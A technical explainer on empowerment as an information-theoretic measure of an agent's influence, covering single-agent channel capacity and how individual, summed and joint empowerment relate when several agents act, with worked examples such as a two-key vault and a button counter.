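# Empowerment with several agents: individual, joint and other agents' empowerment

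## How empowerment is defined for a single agent

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a player in a board game or a piece of software. Empowerment is high when different actions reliably lead to different results, and zero when nothing the agent does makes a difference it could notice.

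Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) while looking for one quantity behind many things that living creatures pursue. For example, sugar lets a bacterium survive longer and travel further, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Othello players already used a crude version of the idea, called mobility, in which they count their available moves and prefer positions with more of them. Unlike a count of moves, empowerment accounts for cases where several moves have the same effect or one move can have several effects.

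Researchers have used empowerment to control robots that have no set task, to evaluate AI agents, and to train assistants that help people without guessing their goals. Empowerment is more complicated when several agents act on the same world, because each one changes what the others can do. The multi-agent versions all build on the single-agent definition.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

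The definition borrows three quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a result that nobody has seen yet. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. Flipping a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

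Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a second observation removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Y. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, each half the time, and a lamp shows the matching colour nine times in ten. An observer who has not looked at the lamp has 1 bit of uncertainty about the button. After a look, 0.47 bits remain, so the lamp carries 0.53 bits about the button.

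A channel is a rule, p(y|x), that gives the probability of each output for each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) use an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* to show why empowerment is defined as a maximum over action distributions. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If the agent picks evenly among the 100, it nearly always lands in state 1, and the mutual information between action and result is only about 0.08 bits. If it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit. The capacity is therefore 1 bit, which is correct for an agent that can reach two distinct states.

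Capacity also distinguishes influence from association, which mutual information alone cannot do because it is symmetric. For example, if someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains, there is a strong statistical link between the umbrella and the wet pavement, even though the umbrella doesn't make the pavement wet. Capacity is calculated as if the agent chose its actions independently of everything else in the world, which removes the link between umbrella and pavement.

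### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's body and surroundings as a channel. The message is a sequence of n actions, and the received signal is what the agent's sensor reads when the sequence is over. Their n-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ).

A stands for actions, S for sensor readings, and the subscripts count time steps. Everything else, such as muscles, walls and weather, affects empowerment only by changing how likely each reading is after given actions.

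In this original form, the agent commits to the whole action sequence in advance and does not react to what it observes along the way, which engineers call open-loop control. In a closed-loop version, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed so far. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version and measures influence on the whole path rather than only the endpoint. This score can never be lower than the open-loop score, because an agent that can react can also follow a fixed sequence, and the path includes the endpoint. It is unclear how much higher the score usually is. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a review of the field's first years, expected little difference in most scenarios, though they cite an example by Capdepuy in which feedback raises the score.

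### A shortcut for predictable worlds

The formula becomes very simple when each action sequence has exactly one result. Mutual information works the same in both directions, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|A). In a deterministic world the second term is zero: anyone who knows the actions knows the result. What remains is H(S), and entropy is largest when all the possible readings are equally likely. The agent can bring that about by choosing one sequence for each reading and picking evenly among them. Empowerment is then

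E = log₂(number of distinct sensor readings the agent can reach).

For example, an agent on an endless square grid might be able to step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, with a sensor that reports its position. In one step it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many of them lead to the same cells. Five return the agent to its starting cell (staying put twice, or stepping out and back in any of four directions), and north-then-east ends on the same cell as east-then-north. The agent can reach only 13 cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the general count for n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For five steps that is 61 cells and 5.93 bits, although the agent has 3,125 sequences to choose from.

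If an agent chose uniformly among the 25 two-step sequences, its actions would transmit only 3.54 bits to its final position, because it would return to its starting cell too often. To transmit the full 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences with probabilities that make all 13 cells equally likely.

### Starting state, horizon and sensor

On an endless empty grid every cell has the same empowerment, but walls make it vary from cell to cell. In a walled 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step values from 1 bit, in cells where the agent can only stay or leave by a single exit, to 2.32 bits, in cells open on all four sides. Five-step values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. An agent seeking high empowerment would therefore move toward certain cells, which in this maze were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others.

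The ranking of states by empowerment can change with the horizon, which is the number of steps considered. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and some randomness. At a horizon of one step, state 2 ranks first with 1 bit, against about 0.77 bits for state 1. At two steps, state 1 overtakes it with about 1.12 bits. State 3 is a trap in which both actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero at every horizon.

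A short horizon leaves out anything the agent could only affect later, but a very long one can make the score useless by giving every state the same value. An agent in a 100-cell maze can get from any cell to any other within 100 steps, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. A sensor that recorded every past action would also make the score useless, because every action sequence would then count as a separate result.

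The choice of sensor matters in ordinary cases too. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* adds a single box to the grid. If the agent can push the box and the sensor reports the box's position, five-step empowerment near the box rises from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because the agent can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the sensor omits the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because moving the box no longer counts as an effect. A box the agent cannot move lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocks some paths. This reduction is the same whether or not the agent can sense the box.

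This dependence is partly a matter of choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the sensor in its equations as a filter that selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. A score in bits therefore means little unless we know what the sensor covers, and scores from different sensors are not comparable.

An agent's empowerment also depends on whether it knows its starting state. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent on an infinite grid with four moves and a position sensor. If the agent knows its position, it can predict the four different readings its moves will produce, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no information about its position, it cannot predict the reading after any move, so its empowerment, computed from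 its own point of view, is zero.

### Computing capacity when results are uncertain

Counting no longer works when an action can have several results. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It searches for the best distribution over actions in repeated rounds:

1. Start with equal probability on every action sequence.
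2. For each sequence, measure how far its results differ from the average results under the current probabilities.
3. Raise the probability of sequences with distinctive results, lower the rest, and rescale so that the total is one.
4. Repeat until the capacity estimate stops changing.

Step 2 measures difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between probability distributions, and step 3 multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that divergence. For the agent with 100 actions, the last action starts with probability 0.01 and is multiplied by 100, giving it a weight of 1. Each of the other 99 also starts at 0.01 but is multiplied by only 1/0.99, so their weights add up to 1 as well. After rescaling, the last action has probability one half, which achieves the capacity of 1 bit in a single round, though noisy channels usually take more.

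The main obstacle to computing empowerment is the number of action sequences. Five actions over ten steps make almost ten million sequences, and in the version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous worlds, the work per round grows with the square of that number. Researchers get around this by sampling sequences, keeping only the most useful ones, or approximating the world with a simpler channel whose capacity is easy to compute. Computing empowerment also requires a model of what each action would do, including actions the agent never takes.

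### What an agent could do and what it does

Empowerment is a channel capacity, so it depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it usually does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left. Two people on the same street corner have the same empowerment, even if one walks straight home every evening and the other wanders all over town.

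Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later outcomes under the policy it actually follows, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Unlike empowerment, it is not maximized over ways of choosing actions. For the same actions and outcomes, it is at most the capacity, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on empowerment. The person who always walks straight home has zero effective empowerment at that corner because the choice is predictable and so carries no information. A low effective score can therefore mean that an agent has few options, or that it has many but usually chooses the same one.

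Maximising the two quantities also leads to different behaviour. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, use the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks high-capacity states climbs to the top, where every route down is open to it. Training for high effective empowerment instead produces a set of distinct routes down the hill. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, and note that later authors have often blurred it.

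Many recent papers use effective empowerment, mostly for practical reasons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which gave the quantity its current name, trains an assistant to increase a person's influence over future states. Data from such a setting show only what the person and the assistant did, not the more capable policies that a capacity calculation would have to consider. Effective empowerment can also be defended on principle, because an assistant that raises it supports what a person is inclined to do, whereas capacity gives equal weight to outcomes the person would never seek. The paper's formula links each current action to a state at a random later time and adds up the results over the future, so its values are not directly comparable with n-step capacities.

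Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use logs of an agent's text interactions to estimate its empowerment. Simple counting doesn't work on these logs because it would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. Their method turns each text into a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, then trains a neural network to estimate the mutual information. They tested it on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94.

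The same experiments show that the effective score reflects both the options an agent has and how well it uses them. When Song and colleagues added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and the agents' average reward fell with it. The agents made less use of the options they had. The score is therefore informative about skill, but a poor guide to what an agent could do if it, or whoever directs it, chose to act differently.

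All these definitions depend on the probabilities that connect an agent's actions to later outcomes, and a second agent in the same world changes those probabilities. For example, suppose a robot is at the end of a narrow corridor and another robot occupies the only cell next to it. If the neighbour moves away, the first robot can stay or leave, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If the neighbour stands still, the first robot can only stay, so its empowerment is zero. Calculating the first robot's empowerment therefore requires an assumption about what the other robot does, which the single-agent definition does not provide.

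## Why individual empowerments do not add up to joint empowerment

The joint empowerment of a group that includes every agent can be calculated without assuming how other agents act, because the group controls all the actions. Each member's individual empowerment depends on such an assumption, so the sum of the individual values changes with the assumption while joint empowerment stays the same.

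The smallest case has two agents and one step. Agent A takes an action A, agent B takes an action B at the same moment, and both then observe the outcome R. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, model this as a multiple-access channel, which in communication theory is a channel with several senders and one receiver. A rule p(r|a,b) gives the probability of each outcome for each pair of actions. Joint empowerment is the capacity of this channel when we treat the two agents as one:

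E(A,B) = max over p(a,b) of I(A,B;R).

The maximum is taken over every joint distribution, including those in which the agents correlate their actions. If the agents have to choose independently, the most they can transmit is the total capacity, which is lower than this maximum in some worlds.

### Assumptions about the other agent

The rule p(r|a,b) is not enough to score agent A alone, because A's influence also depends on B. Let q(b) be the probability that B takes action b. Agent A then acts through the channel

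p(r|a) = Σ q(b) p(r|a,b), summed over b,

and A's individual empowerment is the capacity of that channel.

The simplest choice of q makes B always take the same default action, usually doing nothing. B may instead follow a fixed policy or act at random. A can then know B's probabilities but not what B will do this time, so B's choices are noise in A's channel. We can also treat B's action as known and compute A's influence separately for each action B might take. But as Capdepuy and colleagues point out, an agent with a body cannot know what another agent is doing at the same instant unless both act on shared information. A score based on known actions therefore describes A's influence as seen by an observer who also saw what B did.

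Adding up the individual scores gives the summed empowerment.

### A lock with two keys

Suppose a vault opens only if two agents turn their keys at the same moment. Let A and B be the agents' actions, each 1 if the agent turns its key and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be 1 if the vault opens and 0 otherwise. Then R = A AND B. This is the same as A times B, so communication theorists call it the binary multiplier channel.

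The vault has two possible outcomes, so joint empowerment is at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The agents reach that maximum by opening the vault half the time, which they can do without coordinating. If each turns its key independently with probability 0.707, the vault opens with probability 0.707 × 0.707, or about one half. The total capacity is therefore also 1 bit.

Agent A's individual score depends on what B does with the other key:

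- If B leaves its key alone, the vault stays shut whatever A does, and A's empowerment is 0.
- If B turns its key, the vault opens exactly when A turns its own, and A's empowerment is 1 bit.
- If B flips a coin, A's empowerment is about 0.32 bits.

The last figure, 0.32 bits, is the most information that A's action can convey through the vault's state. The vault always stays shut when A leaves its key alone, and opens half the time when A turns it. A conveys the most information by turning the key two-fifths of the time. The vault then opens with probability 0.2, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.72 bits. An observer who knows A's action still has 1 bit of uncertainty whenever A turns the key and none otherwise, which averages 0.4 bits. Subtracting this from 0.72 bits gives 0.32 bits.

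The lock works the same way for both agents, so B's scores equal A's. The two scores sum to 0 bits if each assumes an idle partner, 0.64 bits if each assumes a random partner, and 2 bits if each assumes a partner who turns the key. Joint empowerment is 1 bit in all three cases, which is more than the first two sums and less than the third.

*Generalized Multiple Access Channels with Confidential Messages* gives a limit of 1 bit for the sum of the two senders' rates in this channel, so the pair can never transmit the 2 bits that their individual empowerments add up to. Agent A can transmit a full bit only while B keeps its key turned, and B then transmits nothing because its action never varies. If they take turns, each can transmit half a bit on average.

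Noise lowers empowerment, but the individual values still don't add up to the joint value. *Deterministic Identification Over Multiple-Access Channels* (2023) includes a version of the lock in which chance sometimes reverses the outcome. If that happens one time in ten, joint empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. Each agent also has 0.53 bits when its partner turns the key, so the individual values sum to 1.06 bits. An agent whose partner doesn't turn the key still has zero empowerment, because its action doesn't change the odds.

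### Two switches, two buttons and two robots

A staircase often has a switch at each end for the same lamp. Flipping one switch turns the lamp on or off, and flipping both leaves it as it was. If R records whether the lamp changed, then R = A XOR B, which is 1 when exactly one agent acts. Joint empowerment is again 1 bit.

If B is certain to leave its switch alone, or certain to flip it, A can choose whether the lamp changes. The same holds for B when A's action is certain, so each agent scores 1 bit and the sum is 2. If each agent instead decides by a fair coin toss, the lamp changes with probability one half whatever the other does, so each scores 0. Capdepuy uses this channel to illustrate synergy, where neither action alone carries any information about the outcome but the two together determine it.

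A bell with two buttons rings if either agent presses its button, so R = A OR B. Each agent has full control of the bell when its partner is idle and none when its partner holds the other button down. The table gives the summed empowerment for each of the three devices, in bits.

| What each score assumes about the other agent | Two-key lock | Staircase lamp | Two-button bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
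| It acts half the time, at random | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| It certainly acts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint empowerment, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither inaction nor random action by the other agents is a neutral baseline. If the others do nothing, the sum of individual empowerments is the lowest possible for the lock and the highest possible for the bell. If they act randomly, no agent has any individual influence over the lamp.

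Movement in space gives less extreme numbers. Capdepuy and colleagues consider two agents side by side on a line, with free cells on both sides. Each can step left, step right or stay, but a step toward the neighbour fails unless the neighbour moves out of the way. The pair can reach six arrangements, and its total capacity is 2.5 bits (2.58 if the agents may correlate their moves).

Under the same rules, each agent's individual empowerment depends on what we assume its neighbour will do. If the neighbour stays put, an agent can only step away or stay where it is, so each agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the two sum to 2 bits. If the neighbour chooses evenly among its three moves, each agent has 1.18 bits and the sum is 2.35. If the neighbour is certain to step away, an agent's three moves all have different results, so each agent has 1.58 bits and the sum is 3.17. The sum can therefore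 be lower or higher than the pair's joint empowerment.

The disagreement disappears if the agents must move left or right on every step. Each of the four combinations of moves then leads to a different arrangement, so an observer can work out both moves from the arrangement. Each agent has exactly 1 bit of empowerment whatever its neighbour does, and the pair has 2 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues classify this channel as non-interfering, even though the agents can bump into each other.

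### A bound for independent actions

A general rule does connect individual and joint information, provided that we hold everyone's behaviour fixed. Suppose that A and B act independently, each with its own probabilities, and that we use these same probabilities in every calculation. Then

I(A;R) + I(B;R) ≤ I(A,B;R) ≤ I(A;R|B) + I(B;R|A).

On the left, each agent's information is what its action reveals about the outcome when the other agent's action is unknown, while on the right the other agent's action is known. Capdepuy calls these the senders' perspective and the receiver's perspective.

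The proof uses the chain rule, which lets us count information in stages. The information that both actions carry about the outcome is what A carries, plus what B adds for someone who already knows A:

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A).

To compare the last term with I(B;R), take the information that B's action shares with A and R together, and count it in both orders:

I(B;A) + I(B;R|A) = I(B;R) + I(B;A|R).

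The agents act independently, so I(B;A) is zero, and

I(B;R|A) = I(B;R) + I(A;B|R).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(B;R|A) is at least as large as I(B;R). Replacing I(B;R|A) with I(B;R) in the chain rule gives the left side of the bound. Swapping the agents in the same argument shows that I(A;R) is at most I(A;R|B), which gives the right side. For two agents, the gap on each side is exactly I(A;B|R), so the joint information is halfway between the two sums.

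This gap measures how strongly the outcome links two actions that were independent beforehand. In the lock example, an observer who sees a shut vault and learns that A turned its key can conclude that B did not. The joint information exceeds the sum on the left whenever such a link exists. If each agent's switch controls only its own lamp, there is no link, and the individual amounts add up exactly to the joint information.

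We can check the bound on the lock when each agent turns its key with probability 0.707:

- The vault opens half the time, so I(A,B;R) is 1 bit.
- An observer who knows only A's action has 0.87 bits of uncertainty left when A turns its key, which happens 71% of the time, and none otherwise. That averages 0.62 bits, so I(A;R) is 0.38 and the sum on the left is 0.77.
- When B turns its key, also 71% of the time, the vault reveals A's action completely. That action has an entropy of 0.87 bits, so I(A;R|B) is 0.62 and the sum on the right is 1.23.

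The result is 0.77 ≤ 1 ≤ 1.23 bits. The same check on the staircase lamp, with both agents flipping coins, gives 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 2 bits.

When two agents' actions are correlated, the joint information they carry about the outcome can be less than the sum of what each carries individually. Capdepuy gives the example of two agents with separate binary outputs, where B always copies A. Each action carries 1 bit about the outcome, but it is the same bit, so the joint information is 1 bit and the sum is 2. The joint information minus the sum is I(A;B|R) − I(A;B), where R is the outcome. This difference is negative whenever the actions share more information before the outcome is known than after.

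### Why the bound can fail for empowerment

Empowerment is a maximum, and each agent's maximum can require different behaviour. Suppose we calculate each agent's empowerment in the lock by assuming that the other turns its key with probability 0.707. Agent A then does best by turning its own key only 42% of the time, which raises its information from 0.38 to 0.51 bits. The same holds for B, so the two empowerments sum to 1.02 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit the pair can jointly transmit.

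The two scores are calculated under incompatible assumptions. A's score is calculated with A turning its key 42% of the time and B 71%, and B's score with A turning its key 71% of the time and B 42%. If both agents turned their keys 42% of the time, each would transmit only 0.26 bits. The sum of the scores grows as the assumed partner becomes more reliable, passing 1 bit when the partner turns its key about 70% of the time and reaching 2 bits when the partner always does.

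The left side of the bound holds again if each agent's best strategy is also the behaviour that the other agent's score assumes. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve its own score by changing its strategy alone. For the lock, we can look for one by starting with each agent turning its key half the time, then repeatedly replacing each agent's strategy with its best reply to the other's. The process settles with each agent turning its key about 39% of the time. Each then scores 0.24 bits, and the sum of 0.48 bits is below 1 bit.

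A weaker form of the right side of the bound still holds after maximisation. If each score is calculated for the most favourable known action of the other agent, the sum is at least the total capacity, because I(A;R|B) is an average over B's actions and an average cannot exceed its largest value. The sums of 2 bits for the lock and 3.17 bits for the two agents on a line are both calculated this way.

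Whether a group's empowerment exceeds the sum of its members' can depend on the assumed background behaviour, even when the world and the available actions stay the same. A reported surplus is therefore evidence of synergy only if the individual scores use the same behaviour as the group score, or if someone shows that the surplus remains under other reasonable assumptions.

### More than two agents

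For n agents who act independently with fixed probabilities, the bound becomes

Σ I(Aᵢ;R) ≤ I(A₁, …, Aₙ;R) ≤ Σ I(Aᵢ;R|A₋ᵢ),

where A₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent i. The chain rule again supplies the proof. It adds the agents one at a time, and each new term measures what an agent contributes for an observer who knows the actions of those already added. With independent actions, knowing more of the others' actions can only raise that contribution or leave it unchanged. Each term is therefore at least I(Aᵢ;R) and at most I(Aᵢ;R|A₋ᵢ).

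The lecture notes *Tensorization* give the exact gap between the lower sum and the joint information. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the actions given the outcome and the product of their individual distributions given the outcome. With more than two agents, the joint information is not always halfway between the two sums. For example, a lamp with three switches, each flipped at random, has a lower sum of 0 bits, a joint information of 1 bit and an upper sum of 3 bits.

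The assumption about what the other agents do matters more as groups grow. If a vault needs ten keys, each held by a different agent, the joint empowerment is still 1 bit. If the other nine agents leave their keys alone, each agent scores 0. If the others flip coins, all nine turn their keys only once in 512 attempts on average, so each agent scores about 0.001 bits and the ten scores add up to about 0.01. If the others all turn their keys, each agent has complete control over whether the vault opens, so each scores 1 bit and the sum is 10.

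Joint empowerment is easier to compare with a single agent's empowerment than with the sum of all the agents' empowerments. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) defines joint empowerment over all the agents' actions and states that it is an upper bound on each agent's own empowerment. This holds because the group could have one member follow its best strategy while the others behave as that member's empowerment calculation assumes. All the actions together would then carry at least as much information about the outcome as that member's action does alone. Joint empowerment is the maximum over everything the group could do, so it is at least as high.

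This argument holds only if the group could itself produce the background behaviour assumed in the member's score, and if the group's outcome covers whatever the member's score covers. For example, a vault might open only when agents A, B and C all turn their keys. If we score A assuming that B and C turn theirs, A scores 1 bit. But A and B score 0 as a pair if we assume that C does nothing. The pair appears weaker than A alone only because the two scores are based on different assumptions about C. A fair comparison holds outsiders' behaviour constant, which becomes important when scoring larger coalitions.

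### What published methods assume

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses an interference channel, in which each agent has its own outcome to control and the other agents' actions are noise. An algorithm repeatedly updates each agent's distribution over actions to be the best reply to the others' distributions, until none of them changes. The individual empowerments are all calculated at this equilibrium, so their sum cannot exceed the information that the group's actions carry, under those same distributions, about all the outcomes together.

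The method has each agent pick the move that leads to the highest score at the next step, assuming that the others' current actions are zero. An agent's move can therefore turn out badly because a neighbour moved at the same time, even though the score itself allows for interference.

In *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents*, Clements and Polani simulate a simplified game of Ultimate Frisbee with two players per team on a 20 × 20 grid. They score a team as one "super agent" by counting the states that its players can reach together, and they assign opponents the default action of standing still. This keeps the calculation small but ignores the opponents' ability to respond. In one run, a player threw the disc to a teammate, and an opponent stepped into its path and caught it. The thrower's search had not included any futures in which an opponent moved. The team's score therefore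 measures how many states it can reach against passive opponents, which can be much larger than the number it can reach in a real game.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv used a form of random action earlier, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*. For two agents on a grid, they collected the results of every possible action by both agents, which amounts to letting each agent's partner act at random. This method doesn't require a theory of what the partner wants, but it gives unlikely actions as much weight as sensible ones. Two people with vault keys would each have only 0.32 bits of empowerment, even if they shared a reason to open the vault.

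*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* scores a human's empowerment by averaging over a robot's actions under the policy the robot actually follows. The score therefore depends on the robot's policy as well as on the human and the world. When the robot holds the vault's second key, the human has 1 bit if the robot always turns the key, 0.32 bits if it does so at random half the time, and 0 bits if it never does. This convention suits evaluating an assistant, because the score changes with the assistant's behaviour even when the human's own abilities stay the same.

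## What coordination adds to a group's capacity

The difference between a group's joint capacity and its total capacity is how much coordination adds. Capdepuy and colleagues studied when this difference exists and how large it can be.

### The model and its simplifications

Two agents sense a shared world, act on it, and sense the result. Both actions go through the next state of the world before either agent senses anything, so no sensor can pick up more about the actions than that state contains. Capdepuy and colleagues concentrate on this bottleneck and simplify everything around it:

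- The agents act only once.
- Both agents observe the whole of the resulting state, R.
- The world always starts in the same state, so R depends only on the actions A and B.
- A single variable, C, stands for everything the agents share before they act, such as a signal that both can see or, for two copies of one AI model, the same training.

Once C is known, the agents choose independently, so any correlation between their actions comes from C. Without C, the model is the ordinary multiple-access channel. Total capacity has the same formula as joint capacity, but allows only plans in which the agents choose independently:

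total capacity = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A,B;R).

Joint capacity can't be the lower of the two, because a group that can correlate its actions can also choose not to.

Over many steps, agents without a ready-made signal would have to create one by acting on the world. This would use up some of the capacity they are trying to increase, a loss that the one-step assumption leaves out.

Joint capacity is also much easier to compute, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds it directly. Total capacity is harder because a mixture of two independent plans is usually a correlated plan, which the definition rules out. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that computing total capacity to high precision is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Scoring a group as one agent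 avoids this difficulty but assumes perfect coordination.

### A counter with two buttons

Suppose two agents each have a button, and a display shows the total number of presses, R = A + B, which is 0, 1 or 2. Communication theorists call this the binary erasure channel, because a display of 1 erases the information about who pressed.

The display depends only on the actions, so the information it carries about them equals its entropy. The table gives the best plan with and without coordination.

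| Actions | Display | Probability, independent agents | Probability, coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither presses | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only A presses | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only B presses | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both press | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Independent agents do best when each chooses its action by flipping a fair coin. The display then shows 1 with probability 1/2, and its entropy is 1.5 bits. Coordinated agents can make all three readings equally likely, which raises the entropy to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, a gain of about 0.085 bits.

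The amount of coordination is I(A;B), the information that one agent's action gives about the other's. Each agent still presses half the time, but the two now do the same thing two-thirds of the time. Knowing A's action therefore reduces the uncertainty about B's from 1 bit to 0.918 bits, so the coordination is 0.082 bits.

### What a shared signal can and cannot add

The agents could carry out the coordinated plan by rolling a die that both can see. Neither presses on a 1, both press on a 6, and on any other number each flips its own coin to decide whether to press. The coin flips give each of the four pairs of actions a probability of 1/6, and the die adds another 1/6 to each of the two matching pairs, which produces the last column of the table.

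If an observer has also seen the die, the information the display gives them about the actions is I(A,B;R|C). Capdepuy and colleagues prove that no shared signal can raise this quantity above the total capacity. I(A,B;R|C) is an average, over the values of C, of the information transmitted when C has that value. For any particular value, the agents choose independently and the channel is the same as before, so the information is at most the total capacity, and therefore so is the average. The agents can reach the total capacity by ignoring the signal.

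Coordination can still raise the group's overall influence, because the outcome also carries information about the signal. C affects R only through the actions, so the chain rule gives

I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C).

With the die, the agents flip coins two-thirds of the time and transmit 1.5 bits when they do, so the last term is 1 bit. The display carries another 0.585 bits about the die. Without the die, the last term is 1.5 bits and the other is 0. Using the die therefore replaces half a bit of information that originates with the agents with slightly more than half a bit that originates with the signal.

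Whether this counts as the group's own influence depends on who controls the signal. If the die belongs to the group, an outsider sees a single agent that transmits 1.585 bits. If a dispatcher picks the number instead of rolling a die, 0.585 of those bits come from the dispatcher.

### Why the gain can exceed the coordination

Capdepuy and colleagues expected the gain in capacity to be no larger than the amount of coordination, and this held for most of the channels they examined. The counter was an exception, with a gain of 0.085 bits for 0.082 bits of coordination. They had no explanation, but suggested that the agents might somehow be using the shared information twice.

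For the counter, a direct calculation explains the result. Let q be the probability that the two agents do the same thing, and let each agent press half the time. An observer of the display learns whether the actions matched, which is worth h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If they matched, the observer also learns which action both took, which is worth 1 more bit. The display therefore carries h(q) + q bits. The coordination is 1 − h(q), so the gain over 1.5 bits is

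gain = (q − ½) − coordination.

As q rises above one half, the first term grows in proportion to the change, while the coordination grows only with its square. A small amount of coordination is therefore extremely productive:

| Probability of matching | Coordination (bits) | Gain (bits) | Gain per bit of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.0097 | 34 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 5.9 |
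| 0.60 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 2.4 |
| 0.667 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 1.04 |

Capdepuy and colleagues made their comparison at the joint capacity (the bottom row). At that point, any more coordination would reduce the total, so the last part of the coordination has added almost nothing. Capdepuy and colleagues mention that the effect was stronger in other experiments, at rates below capacity.

### How large the gain can be

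To find out how much coordination can add, Capdepuy and colleagues searched a grid of channels. Each agent had two actions, the world had four possible outcomes, and every probability was a multiple of one quarter. There are 35 such distributions over four outcomes, and each channel assigns one to each of the four pairs of actions, which gives 35⁴, or 1,500,625 channels. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity, either in this search or in others with different numbers of actions. Capdepuy had already conjectured this limit for channels of this size but could not prove it.

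The limit does hold whenever one of the agents has only two actions. Suppose agent A has m actions, and let p*(a,b) be the probability of the pair (a,b) under the best coordinated plan. Let A choose evenly among its actions, and let B independently choose each action b with its overall probability under that plan, p*(b). The pair (a,b) then has probability p*(b)/m. This is at least p*(a,b)/m, because B can't take action b together with a more often than it takes b at all.

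The independent plan is therefore a mixture that contains the coordinated plan with weight 1/m. Mutual information is concave in the input probabilities, which means that a mixture of plans transmits at least the weighted average of what each plan transmits. The independent plan must then transmit at least 1/m of the joint capacity, so

joint capacity ≤ m × total capacity.

For m = 2, coordination can at most double capacity, and some channels reach this limit. Suppose two agents each pick red or green, and a light shows their colour if they agree and a random colour if they don't. Coordinated agents control the light completely, so their capacity is 1 bit. Independent agents do best by choosing each colour with equal probability, but they then disagree half the time, so their capacity is only 0.5 bits.

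With more actions, the doubling limit fails. Suppose that each agent names a number from 1 to 16, and a display shows the number if they match and "fail" if they don't. Coordinated agents can make all 17 displays equally likely, which gives 4.09 bits. Independent agents can transmit only about 1.5 bits, by each flipping a coin to choose between the same two numbers, because a wider choice makes them fail too often. Adding numbers raises the joint capacity without limit but doesn't change the independent agents' total capacity. This device needs at least eight numbers to exceed the doubling limit, so a search over small sets of actions would miss this counterexample.

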